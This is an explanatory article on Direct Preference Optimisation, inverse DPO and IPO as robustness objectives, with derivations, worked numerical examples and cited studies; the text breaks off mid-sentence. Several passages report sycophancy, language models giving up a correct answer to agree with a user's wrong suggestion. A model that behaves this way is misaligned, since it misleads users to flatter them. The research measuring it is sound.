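# Direct Preference Optimisation and inverse DPO as robustness objectives: what they do and do not guarantee

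## Preference training, reference models and perturbed prompts

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to get the result of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the most successful method for fitting language models to people's preferences. Researchers have since used DPO to train for robustness, meaning that a model that answers a request correctly should still do so when the user misspells a word or adds an irrelevant remark. Some apply DPO unchanged to pairs of answers that they collect on altered prompts. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, instead kept the answer fixed and contrasted prompts, a method they called "inverse DPO". Both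 approaches use the probabilities that a language model assigns to whole answers.

### The probability of an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It first gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding 10 to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because softmax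 depends only on the differences between logits.

To write an answer, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

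The letter π stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. Here the policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers given a prompt. Suppose the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "Charles", then 0.95 to "Darwin", then 0.9 to the marker that ends the answer. The answer "Charles Darwin" therefore has probability 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.684. The probabilities of all possible answers, including "Darwin", "It was Charles Darwin" and every wrong answer, sum to 1.

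Long answers have tiny probabilities (a hundred tokens at 0.9 each multiply to about 0.00003), so researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product of token probabilities into a sum. The log-probability of "Charles Darwin" is −0.22 − 0.05 − 0.11 = −0.38. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the answer.

Training methods also need a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and the usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The RLHF Book's *Definitions & Background* gives the formula:

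$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

If P gives the answers yes and no probabilities of 90% and 10%, and Q gives them 50% each, then the divergence of P from Q is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping P and Q gives 0.51, so the measure is not symmetric. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. It grows without bound as Q's probability for something that P often produces shrinks towards zero.

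### Training on human preferences

Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of a language model into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Instruction tuning continues next-token prediction on instructions paired with good responses. The last stage, preference alignment, uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt with two answers, one preferred and one dispreferred. In their example, a user asks how to embezzle money. The preferred answer declines and points out that embezzlement is a felony, while the dispreferred one suggests starting with fake expense reports.

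RLHF uses these pairs in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that assigns a number $r(x,y)$ to an answer. People do not choose with perfect consistency, so the fitting needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

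If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. The chance for the answer with the higher reward is 73% when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and more than 99% when it is 5. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as likely as possible. It does not determine the absolute level of the rewards, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a given prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged.

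In the second step developers train the policy to earn more reward while staying near a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before this step. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where the constant β (beta) sets the price of departing from the reference model. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between a good answer with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. Moving to 90% and 10% raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9, at a divergence of 0.37. With β at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.04 and the move pays. With β at 2 the penalty is 0.74, and the policy does better by staying where it was.

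Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model learned from answers like those the reference model writes, so its scores are accurate only for similar answers. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. Without it, a model learns too much from a given reward and gets worse outside the training distribution, which Lambert calls "over-optimization" in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

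The second step is also cumbersome because developers must keep sampling fresh answers during training. The standard algorithm also needs another network to estimate the reward expected from the current state, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO aims at the same objective but trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In both methods, the objective averages over the prompts in the training data, so it does not measure how the model behaves on misspelled versions that are missing from the data.

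### Perturbed prompts and what they cost

A clean prompt is a request as the user intended it. A perturbed prompt is the same request with a change that should not affect the right answer.

| Form | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Clean | A train travels 60 miles in 90 minutes. What is its average speed in miles per hour? |
| Typos | A train travles 60 miles in 90 minutse. Waht is its averahe speed in miles per hour? |
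| Word substitution | A train covers 60 miles in 90 minutes. What is its mean speed in miles per hour? |
| Irrelevant text | A train travels 60 miles in 90 minutes. What is its average speed in miles per hour? Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives. |
| Misleading cue | A train travels 60 miles in 90 minutes. What is its average speed in miles per hour? I think it is 54, but what do you think? |

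The answer is 40 in every row. Yang and colleagues give the remark about cats as an example of an addition to a maths problem. The last row follows a pattern from *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), in which Irpan, Turner and colleagues inserted a user's preference for a wrong option into multiple-choice questions. A model that goes along with the user's mistake is called sycophantic. Irpan and colleagues treat this as a failure of robustness like any other, because the model gives the right answer when the user's preference is left out.

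Ensuring that a change to a prompt doesn't change the correct answer takes care. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a perturbation as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost. They had a language model judge 2,400 questions altered in the riskiest ways, and it found five failures, which came from edits such as splitting the phrase "greater than". Yang and colleagues instead call a prompt clean if the model performs nearly as well on it as on the best possible prompt, so a prompt with a harmless typo is still clean, and the same text can be clean for one model and noisy for another.

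How much accuracy do such changes cost? Romanou and colleagues perturbed six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded, for each family of perturbations, the loss under its most harmful member. Word-level changes such as typos, deleted words and extra spaces cost Claude Opus 4.5 an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, 9.3. Padding the prompt with stray spaces, quotation marks or line breaks cost the small open model Llama 3.1 8B 21.6 points but Claude only 1.9. Paraphrases written by another language model did little harm to most models, though GPT-5 lost 5.7 points. (The typos were heavy. By default each word had a 50% chance of getting one, which is worse than most people type.)

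Lighter typing errors also lower accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one character in 10% of the words on four reasoning benchmarks. When the errors were slips to a neighbouring key, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With its reasoning mode on, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Filler such as "um" had almost no effect on the open models tested. On school maths problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on clean prompts, 84.0% with filler and 56.9% with swapped letters.

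Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to tokenisation, because a typo breaks a familiar word into rare fragments, whereas filler adds common tokens and leaves the others intact. Across 4,160 examples, fragmentation was the best single predictor of a right answer turning wrong. A smaller controlled test only partly supports this explanation. Keyboard slips did more damage than neutral padding of the same length, but swapped letters did less, even though they fragmented the text as much as keyboard slips did.

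Longer irrelevant text is more harmful. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested models on eleven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 when a random document accompanied the question, to 62.5 with an unrelated chat history, and to 48.0 with distracting text written for each task. The average is a harmonic mean, which a few low scores pull down sharply. With the chat history, for instance, the score on one tool-use test dropped from 74.8 to 40.0, while the score on a question-answering test barely changed.

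Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, measured how a user's wrong opinion affects accuracy on probability problems. Adding a bare wrong answer to the prompt reduced accuracy by 11% relative to its former level, and adding a wrong answer with an invented justification reduced it by 7%. The reduction was 34% when the justification was faulty reasoning that another model had actually produced. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 open checkpoints and found deference to a claim in the prompt in every base model, before any preference training. A different habit, dropping an answer already given when the user objects, appeared mainly afterwards.

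### Three properties called robustness

Papers on preference training use "robustness" for several things, and evidence for one of them can be worthless for another.

One measure of robustness is average accuracy on altered prompts, with the perturbations drawn at random from a stated mix. A model that answers nine out of ten versions of a question correctly scores 90% on that question. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) study something close to this, under the name "non-adversarial robustness", in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*.

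Worst-case robustness means correct behaviour on every perturbation in a stated set, and by that standard the same model scores zero on the same question. The two measures can differ widely. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Cao and colleagues for Llama-2-70B-chat, an old model, in which the best and worst prompts differed by 45.48 points and the worst scored as low as 9.38%. The Brittlebench losses fall between the two measures, because Romanou and colleagues picked the most harmful type of perturbation for a whole benchmark. Picking the most harmful typo for each question could do at least as much damage, and probably much more.

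Tolerance of wrong preference labels concerns the training data instead. Suppose an annotator carelessly marks the advice on fake expense reports as the better answer. A training method is robust in this sense if a moderate number of such errors hardly changes the resulting model. Liu and colleagues list label noise among the data-quality problems of DPO. The training prompts may contain no errors, so a method that tolerates mislabelled pairs could still produce a model that fails on a misspelled question.

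### Two ways of building a contrast

DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, so using it to train for robustness to perturbed prompts means choosing which prompt and which two answers to use. Irpan and colleagues tried DPO as a baseline, with the perturbed prompt as the prompt, the model's answer to the clean prompt as the preferred answer, and its answer to the perturbed prompt as the dispreferred one. In the train example, where the user suggests 54, the preferred answer would be 40 and the dispreferred answer 54.

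Inverse DPO compares two prompts for the same answer, which Yang and colleagues call "different inputs under the same output". Here the answer stays 40, and the training contrasts the train question with a prompt for another task.

The probabilities in the two constructions behave differently, even though the constructions look symmetric. The probabilities of all answers to one prompt sum to 1, so 40 and 54 cannot both be likely replies to the train question. The probabilities of one answer after different prompts have no such limit, so 40 can have a probability of 0.9 after both the train question and "What is 8 times 5?"

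## How DPO turns preference pairs into a training loss

In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model and then train the policy against it. Rafailov and colleagues used algebra to remove the second step. For any given reward, a formula gives the optimal policy for that step, and the formula can be inverted to give a reward for which a given policy is optimal. DPO therefore uses the policy in place of the reward model and fits it directly to people's choices.

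A prompt with three possible answers, "good", "bad" and "other", is enough to illustrate every step. The reference model gives these answers probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, their rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and β is 0.5.

### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is a sum over answers:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

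A policy that copies the reference model scores 0.2, because it receives the reward a fifth of the time and incurs no penalty. A policy that always gives the good answer receives a reward of 1, but its divergence from the reference is log(1/0.2), or 1.61, and the resulting penalty of 0.80 lowers its score to about 0.2. The highest-scoring policy is between these two.

Rafailov and colleagues take the exact optimum from earlier work:

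$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. It then divides by the normalising constant Z(x) so the probabilities sum to 1.

The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives

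$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Putting this expression in place of the reward in $J(\pi)$ makes the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only policy with the highest score.

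In the example, exp(1/0.5) is about 7.39, and the calculation runs as follows.

| Answer | Reference | Reward | Reference × exp(reward/β) | Optimal policy | β log(optimal/reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.2 | 1 | 1.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| bad | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.13 | −0.41 |
| other | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.22 | −0.41 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 2.28 | 1 | |

The optimal policy scores β log Z, or 0.41, about twice the score of either extreme. "Bad" and "other" have equal rewards, so their probabilities shrink but keep their original ratio of 3 to 5. The result depends heavily on β. At β = 0.1 the good answer would have a probability above 0.999, and at β = 5 it would have only 0.23.

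Using the formula directly, without training, is impractical because it requires computing Z. This is quick with three answers, but for a real model Z is a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ answers of length 20 alone, and even estimating the sum takes a lot of computation.

### Writing the reward in terms of the policy

In the rearranged formula, the reward is the sum of two terms. The first, β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, is the implicit reward. The second, β log Z(x), depends on the prompt but not on the answer. In the example it is 0.41, and adding it to the implicit rewards of 0.59, −0.41 and −0.41 gives the original rewards of 1, 0 and 0.

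A Bradley-Terry model depends only on the differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the implicit rewards predict the same choices as the original rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this holds for any reward function, provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every answer some probability. Adding the right constant for each prompt then turns any reward function into the implicit reward of some policy, and only one choice of constants does this. Replacing the reward model with a policy therefore excludes no Bradley-Terry preferences, at least if the policy can be any distribution over answers.

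Now take two answers to the same prompt, $y_w$ (preferred) and $y_l$ (dispreferred). The Bradley-Terry model needs the difference between their rewards. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so subtraction removes it:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(\hat r^*(x,y_w)-\hat r^*(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \hat r^*(x,y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

This cancellation makes DPO practical because it removes the sum over 10⁹⁴ answers. It works because both answers share a prompt; two different prompts would have two constants, which generally would not cancel. The quantity to which σ applies, called the margin, is the difference between the two implicit rewards. For "good" and "bad" it is 0.59 − (−0.41) = 1, which equals the original reward gap and corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers "good".

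### The loss

So far the policy has been the unknown optimum. DPO replaces it with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely. That means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m_\theta)\big],\qquad m_\theta=\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

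where the average runs over the preference pairs in the data, $m_\theta$ is the margin, and $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward of the model in training:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$ This is the loss that developers already used to fit reward models, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's output.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which disputes that the two methods are equivalent for every reference model, regroups the terms to make the margin easier to picture. The margin is β times the difference between the two answers' log-ratio under the policy and their log-ratio under the reference model. At the optimum of the example, these log-ratios are log(0.65/0.13) = 1.59 and log(0.2/0.3) = −0.41. Their difference is 2, and multiplying it by β = 0.5 gives the margin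 of 1.

Computing the loss for a pair takes four numbers: the log-probabilities of both answers under the model being trained and under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues implement this in a few lines of code. Xiao, Wang and colleagues, whose survey of DPO covers work up to September 2025, count four models in memory at once for RLHF and two for DPO.

Training normally starts from a copy of the reference model, so every margin is initially 0 and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69, whichever answer was preferred. Suppose annotators compare "good" with "bad" many times and choose "good" 73% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. A policy with a margin of 1 has a loss of 0.31 on the pairs where "good" won and 1.31 on the others, for an average of 0.58. Raising the margin to 2 lowers the loss on the first group to 0.13 but raises it to 2.13 on the second, which increases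 the average to 0.66.

The minimum is at 1, the log of the odds of 73 to 27. More generally, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, state that a function assigning a margin to every pair minimises the expected loss if and only if each margin equals the log-odds of the preference. So as long as people sometimes disagree about a pair, raising its margin past the log-odds increases the expected loss. If the labels are unanimous, the log-odds are infinite and no finite margin minimises the loss.

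Wills and colleagues also warn against overinterpreting a positive margin, which means only that the policy favours the preferred answer over the other more than the reference model does. A policy that gave "good" a probability of 0.25 and "bad" 0.30 would have a positive margin, since the reference ratio was 0.2 to 0.3, but it would still produce the bad answer more often.

### The gradient and its weight

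Training changes the parameters in small steps against the gradient of the loss, which is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat r_\theta$ is again the implicit reward. The reference model's probabilities do not appear in the last bracket because the model is frozen and its gradient is zero. That bracket gives the direction of the step, towards a higher log-probability for the preferred answer relative to the dispreferred one.

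The factor in front of it is a weight equal to the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that the annotator would have made the opposite choice. DPO therefore concentrates on the pairs that the implicit rewards rank wrongly. The weight is 0.5 for every pair when training starts. Later, it is 0.88 for a pair that the policy ranks the wrong way round by a margin of 2, and 0.007 for a pair that it ranks correctly by a margin of 5, which has almost no influence on training.

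Suppose training adjusts the logits of the three answers directly. With a step size of 1, one update on a pair with "good" preferred to "bad" raises the logit of "good" by 0.25 and lowers that of "bad" by 0.25. The probabilities move from 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 to about 0.26, 0.24 and 0.50. The margin is now 0.25, and the weight for the next such pair falls to 0.44.

When some preference labels are reversed, their gradients oppose those of the correct labels, and the policy moves until the two cancel. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, average the gradient over the labels and find that its size depends on the true preference probability minus the probability the policy implies. If the true probability is 0.73, this difference is 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23 at the start of training. At a margin of 1, the correct labels make up 73% of the pairs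 and have a weight of 0.27, while the reversed labels make up 27% and have a weight of 0.73. Training stops there because both products are 0.73 × 0.27, so the average gradient is zero.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that the weight is essential. They compared DPO with "unlikelihood" training, which makes the preferred answer more likely and the dispreferred one less likely without the weight. On Reddit posts, a model trained this way produced summaries that were mostly the word "when" repeated. Unlikelihood training also drops the reference model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weight, but it shows that training without either can make a model's output useless.

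### The guarantee and its premises

The derivation shows that, under four assumptions, DPO returns the same policy as RLHF would if it optimised the true reward perfectly with the same reference model and β. The assumptions are that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy class (the set of policies the model can represent) includes every distribution over answers, that the data contain enough comparisons of all relevant answers, and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

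At the exact minimum, each margin equals the log-odds of the preference, which equal the reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model. If comparisons connect all the answers to a prompt, the implicit reward therefore differs from the true reward by a single constant for that prompt. The policy's probabilities must sum to 1, so the constant is β log Z(x) and the policy is π*.

| Premise | What it requires | In the example |
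|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry labels | The chance of preferring an answer is the logistic function of the reward difference | People choose "good" over either alternative 73% of the time, and split evenly between "bad" and "other" |
| Unrestricted policy class | The model can represent any distribution over answers to each prompt | Some setting of the parameters gives 0.65, 0.13 and 0.22 |
| Sufficient comparisons | The data determine the preference probabilities and link all relevant answers | Many labels on "good" against "bad" and on "bad" against "other" |
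| Exact minimisation | Training reaches the lowest possible expected loss | Training ends with a margin of exactly 1 between "good" and "bad" |

Shi and colleagues prove a version of the result that assumes infinite data and requires only that the policy class contain the optimal policy. They point out that the original paper assumed a "tabular" model, which has a separate adjustable number for every answer to every prompt. Language models don't work this way, because all of a model's answers depend on the same parameters.

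The third premise is harder to meet than it looks. If the data compare only "good" with "bad", the loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, which should be 4.93. A policy that gives "other" 0.90, "good" 0.083 and "bad" 0.017 satisfies this as well as the RLHF optimum does. Adding comparisons between "bad" and "other" determines all three probabilities. The data need not compare "good" with "other" directly, because the reward gap between them is the sum of the gaps from "good" to "bad" and from "bad" to "other". In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that under the Bradley-Terry model the minimiser recovers the right preference probabilities for the prompts and pairs that the data compare, but their result does not extend to other prompts and pairs.

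*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter version of this premise. It requires a finite limit on how many times more probable an answer could be under any policy than under the distribution that supplied the training answers. The paper proves that this condition, called global coverage, is necessary and sufficient for methods like DPO to reach the optimum. If the training answers come from the reference model, the limit in the example is 5, because a policy could raise the probability of "good" from 0.2 to 1. For a hundred-token answer with a probability of 0.00003, the limit is above 30,000.

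A weaker guarantee, that DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy, does not require the Bradley-Terry premise. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that this guarantee holds even when annotators have different tastes and no single reward explains their choices. Both methods fit the same Bradley-Terry loss, so both reweight the reference model by the same fitted reward. The premise is needed to make that fitted reward the true one, so without it both methods can be wrong.

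DPO can also do well when the premises fail. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-2-large continue the openings of film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and labelled the more positive one in each pair as preferred. The same pair always gets the same label, so the labels do not follow the Bradley-Terry model with any finite reward. DPO still achieved higher reward than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, at every level of divergence from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the true reward. This is good evidence that the loss works as an optimisation method on a simple task with short prompts and a known reward.

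### Which prompts the guarantee covers

The derivation treats each prompt separately, and the guarantee holds for prompts in the training distribution. Song and colleagues' coverage condition likewise applies only to prompts with positive probability in that distribution.

Suppose the three answers respond to the question about the train's speed, and the training data contain only the clean version of that question. One policy gives the good answer a probability of 0.65 on both the clean version and the version with typos. Another gives it 0.65 on the clean version but 0.01 on the version with typos. Both policies have the same DPO loss, and both satisfy the guarantee.

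The derivation also assumes an unrestricted policy class, which makes this worse. In a tabular model, the two spellings are separate entries, so training on one does not change the other. A neural network shares its parameters across prompts, so training on the clean question will also change the answers to the misspelled one, quite possibly for the better. But that change depends on how the network generalises, which the derivation does not bound.

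Experiments on unfamiliar prompts have given mixed results. Rafailov and colleagues gave news articles to models trained to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's. Xiao and colleagues, however, rate DPO as weaker than RLHF on prompts unlike the training data, because the policy overfits to its preference pairs. The news test changed the type of document but not the spelling, so it is weak evidence about how a DPO-trained model handles typos or misleading cues.

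## What DPO assumes about the preference labels

DPO recovers the policy that RLHF would find with the true reward only if the preference labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Real labels often depart from this model because some pairs get the same label every time, which would require an infinite reward gap, and because some labels are wrong.

### When one answer always wins

If people always choose "good" over "bad", the fitted reward gap has to be infinite. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty then no longer limits how far the optimum lies from the reference model. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of "good" against "bad" by exp(gap/β), so an infinite gap gives "bad" a probability of zero however large β is.

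Small samples cause the same problem even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer "good", three annotators will unanimously choose it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and a single annotator's label is always unanimous. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) note in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that developers often have only one label per pair. According to Azar and colleagues, RLHF suffers less in practice because developers regularise its separate reward model, which DPO lacks. The regularised model underfits the labels, so its rewards stay finite.

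In a finite training run, β still has some influence. The gradient is close to zero once the margin reaches 5. Because the margin is β times the change in the log-odds, reaching 5 means multiplying the odds of "good" against "bad" by about 22,000 if β is 0.5, but only by 2.7 if β is 5. A large β or stopping early can therefore keep the policy fairly close to the reference model. This may be why DPO did well in Rafailov and colleagues' film-review test, where the labels never varied.

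Longer training removes the protection. Azar and colleagues used DPO to train a policy to choose among three answers, with one preference label for each pair. One answer was preferred to both others, and after 18,000 steps the policy gave it a probability of essentially 1 at every β they tried.

### Identity preference optimisation

Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the reward with the chance of winning a comparison. IPO maximises

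$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where μ is the distribution that supplied the training answers. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO maximise the same expression with the log-odds of P in place of P. Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a winning chance from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.4. Under IPO these gains are 0.009 and 0.1. A winning chance cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty always competes with something bounded.

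The formula for the optimal policy still applies, with an answer's average winning chance as its reward. Write $h$ for the change in the log-odds of two answers from the reference model to the policy:

$$h_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

At the optimum, $h$ equals the difference between the two winning chances, divided by β. Suppose "good" and "bad" are equally likely under μ and "good" always beats "bad". If an answer compared with itself counts as half a win, "good" wins 3/4 of the time and "bad" 1/4, so $h$ should be 1/(2β).

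To train on recorded labels, IPO pulls $h$ towards 1/β for a win and towards 0 for a loss. Each pair counts in both orders, which gives $(h-1/\beta)^2+h^2$. Up to a constant and a factor of 2, this is the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_\theta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

DPO's margin is $\beta h$, where $h$ is the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one under the trained model, minus the same log-odds under the reference model. For a unanimous pair, IPO sets a target of 1/2 for this margin and penalises any overshoot. If the reference model gives "good" and "bad" 50% each and every label prefers "good", the optimal probability of "good" under IPO is $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

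| β | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.52 |

IPO restores β's role only for the odds between compared answers. As with DPO, a policy can keep two answers in the right ratio while moving both far from their reference probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the KL penalty can therefore fail in IPO too.

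### Labels supplied by a rule

In robustness training, the preference labels often come from a rule. Irpan and colleagues' rule is to prefer the clean prompt's answer, so in the train example 40 is always preferred to 54, and more data would never produce a conflicting label. The log-odds of the preference are therefore infinite, and the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the policy moves.

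When a sum has one right answer, the developer wants the probability of a wrong answer such as 54 to be near zero. But the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, even after the probability of 54 is negligible. Cutting that probability from one in a thousand to one in a million makes almost no difference to users, but the updates that do so also change the model's answers to other prompts. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which applies IPO to adversarial safety training, argues for IPO on the grounds that DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can swamp the KL term.

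### How flipped labels change the optimum

Now suppose that the labels vary as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, but something reverses each one with probability η, independently of the content. If the true chance of preferring "good" is P, the recorded chance is

$$\tilde P=(1-\eta)P+\eta(1-P)=P+(1-2P)\,\eta$$

With P at 0.9 and η at 0.2, the recorded preference probability is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. DPO's expected loss is lowest when the margin matches the recorded log-odds, so the learned preference is also 0.74, as Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO*. The margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. At β = 0.5, the policy multiplies the reference odds of "good" by 8, when it should multiply them by 81.

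Flipping labels at random with probability η multiplies each preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2η, so the same answer stays ahead as long as η is below one half. Noise rates in real data are high enough to matter. Liang and colleagues cite studies that put noise, including ambiguous labels, at 20% to 40%. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites reports that over 25% of the feedback in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, is inconsistent.

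Rule-built labels can be worse, because a rule can mislabel the same pair every time. Suppose the model answers the clean train question with 45, which is wrong, and the misspelled one with 40, which is right. A rule that always favours the clean answer will always label 45 as preferred. For this pair η is 1, and the formula turns P into 1 − P. An average error rate of 20% over the dataset would not show that some pairs always train the model towards the wrong answer.

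### Correcting for a known flip rate

Label smoothing, the simplest repair, treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε. Applied to DPO, it gives a method called conservative DPO (cDPO), whose loss adds a little of the loss for the opposite label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)+\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)$ is the DPO loss with $y_w as the preferred answer. The gradient weight is DPO's weight minus ε, so it reaches zero at a finite margin (1.39 for ε = 0.2). Label smoothing therefore solves the problem of unanimous labels, but it does not undo flips. If flips have already lowered the recorded preference from 0.9 to 0.74, smoothing with ε = 0.2 lowers it further, to 0.64.

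Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the opposite loss and rescale:

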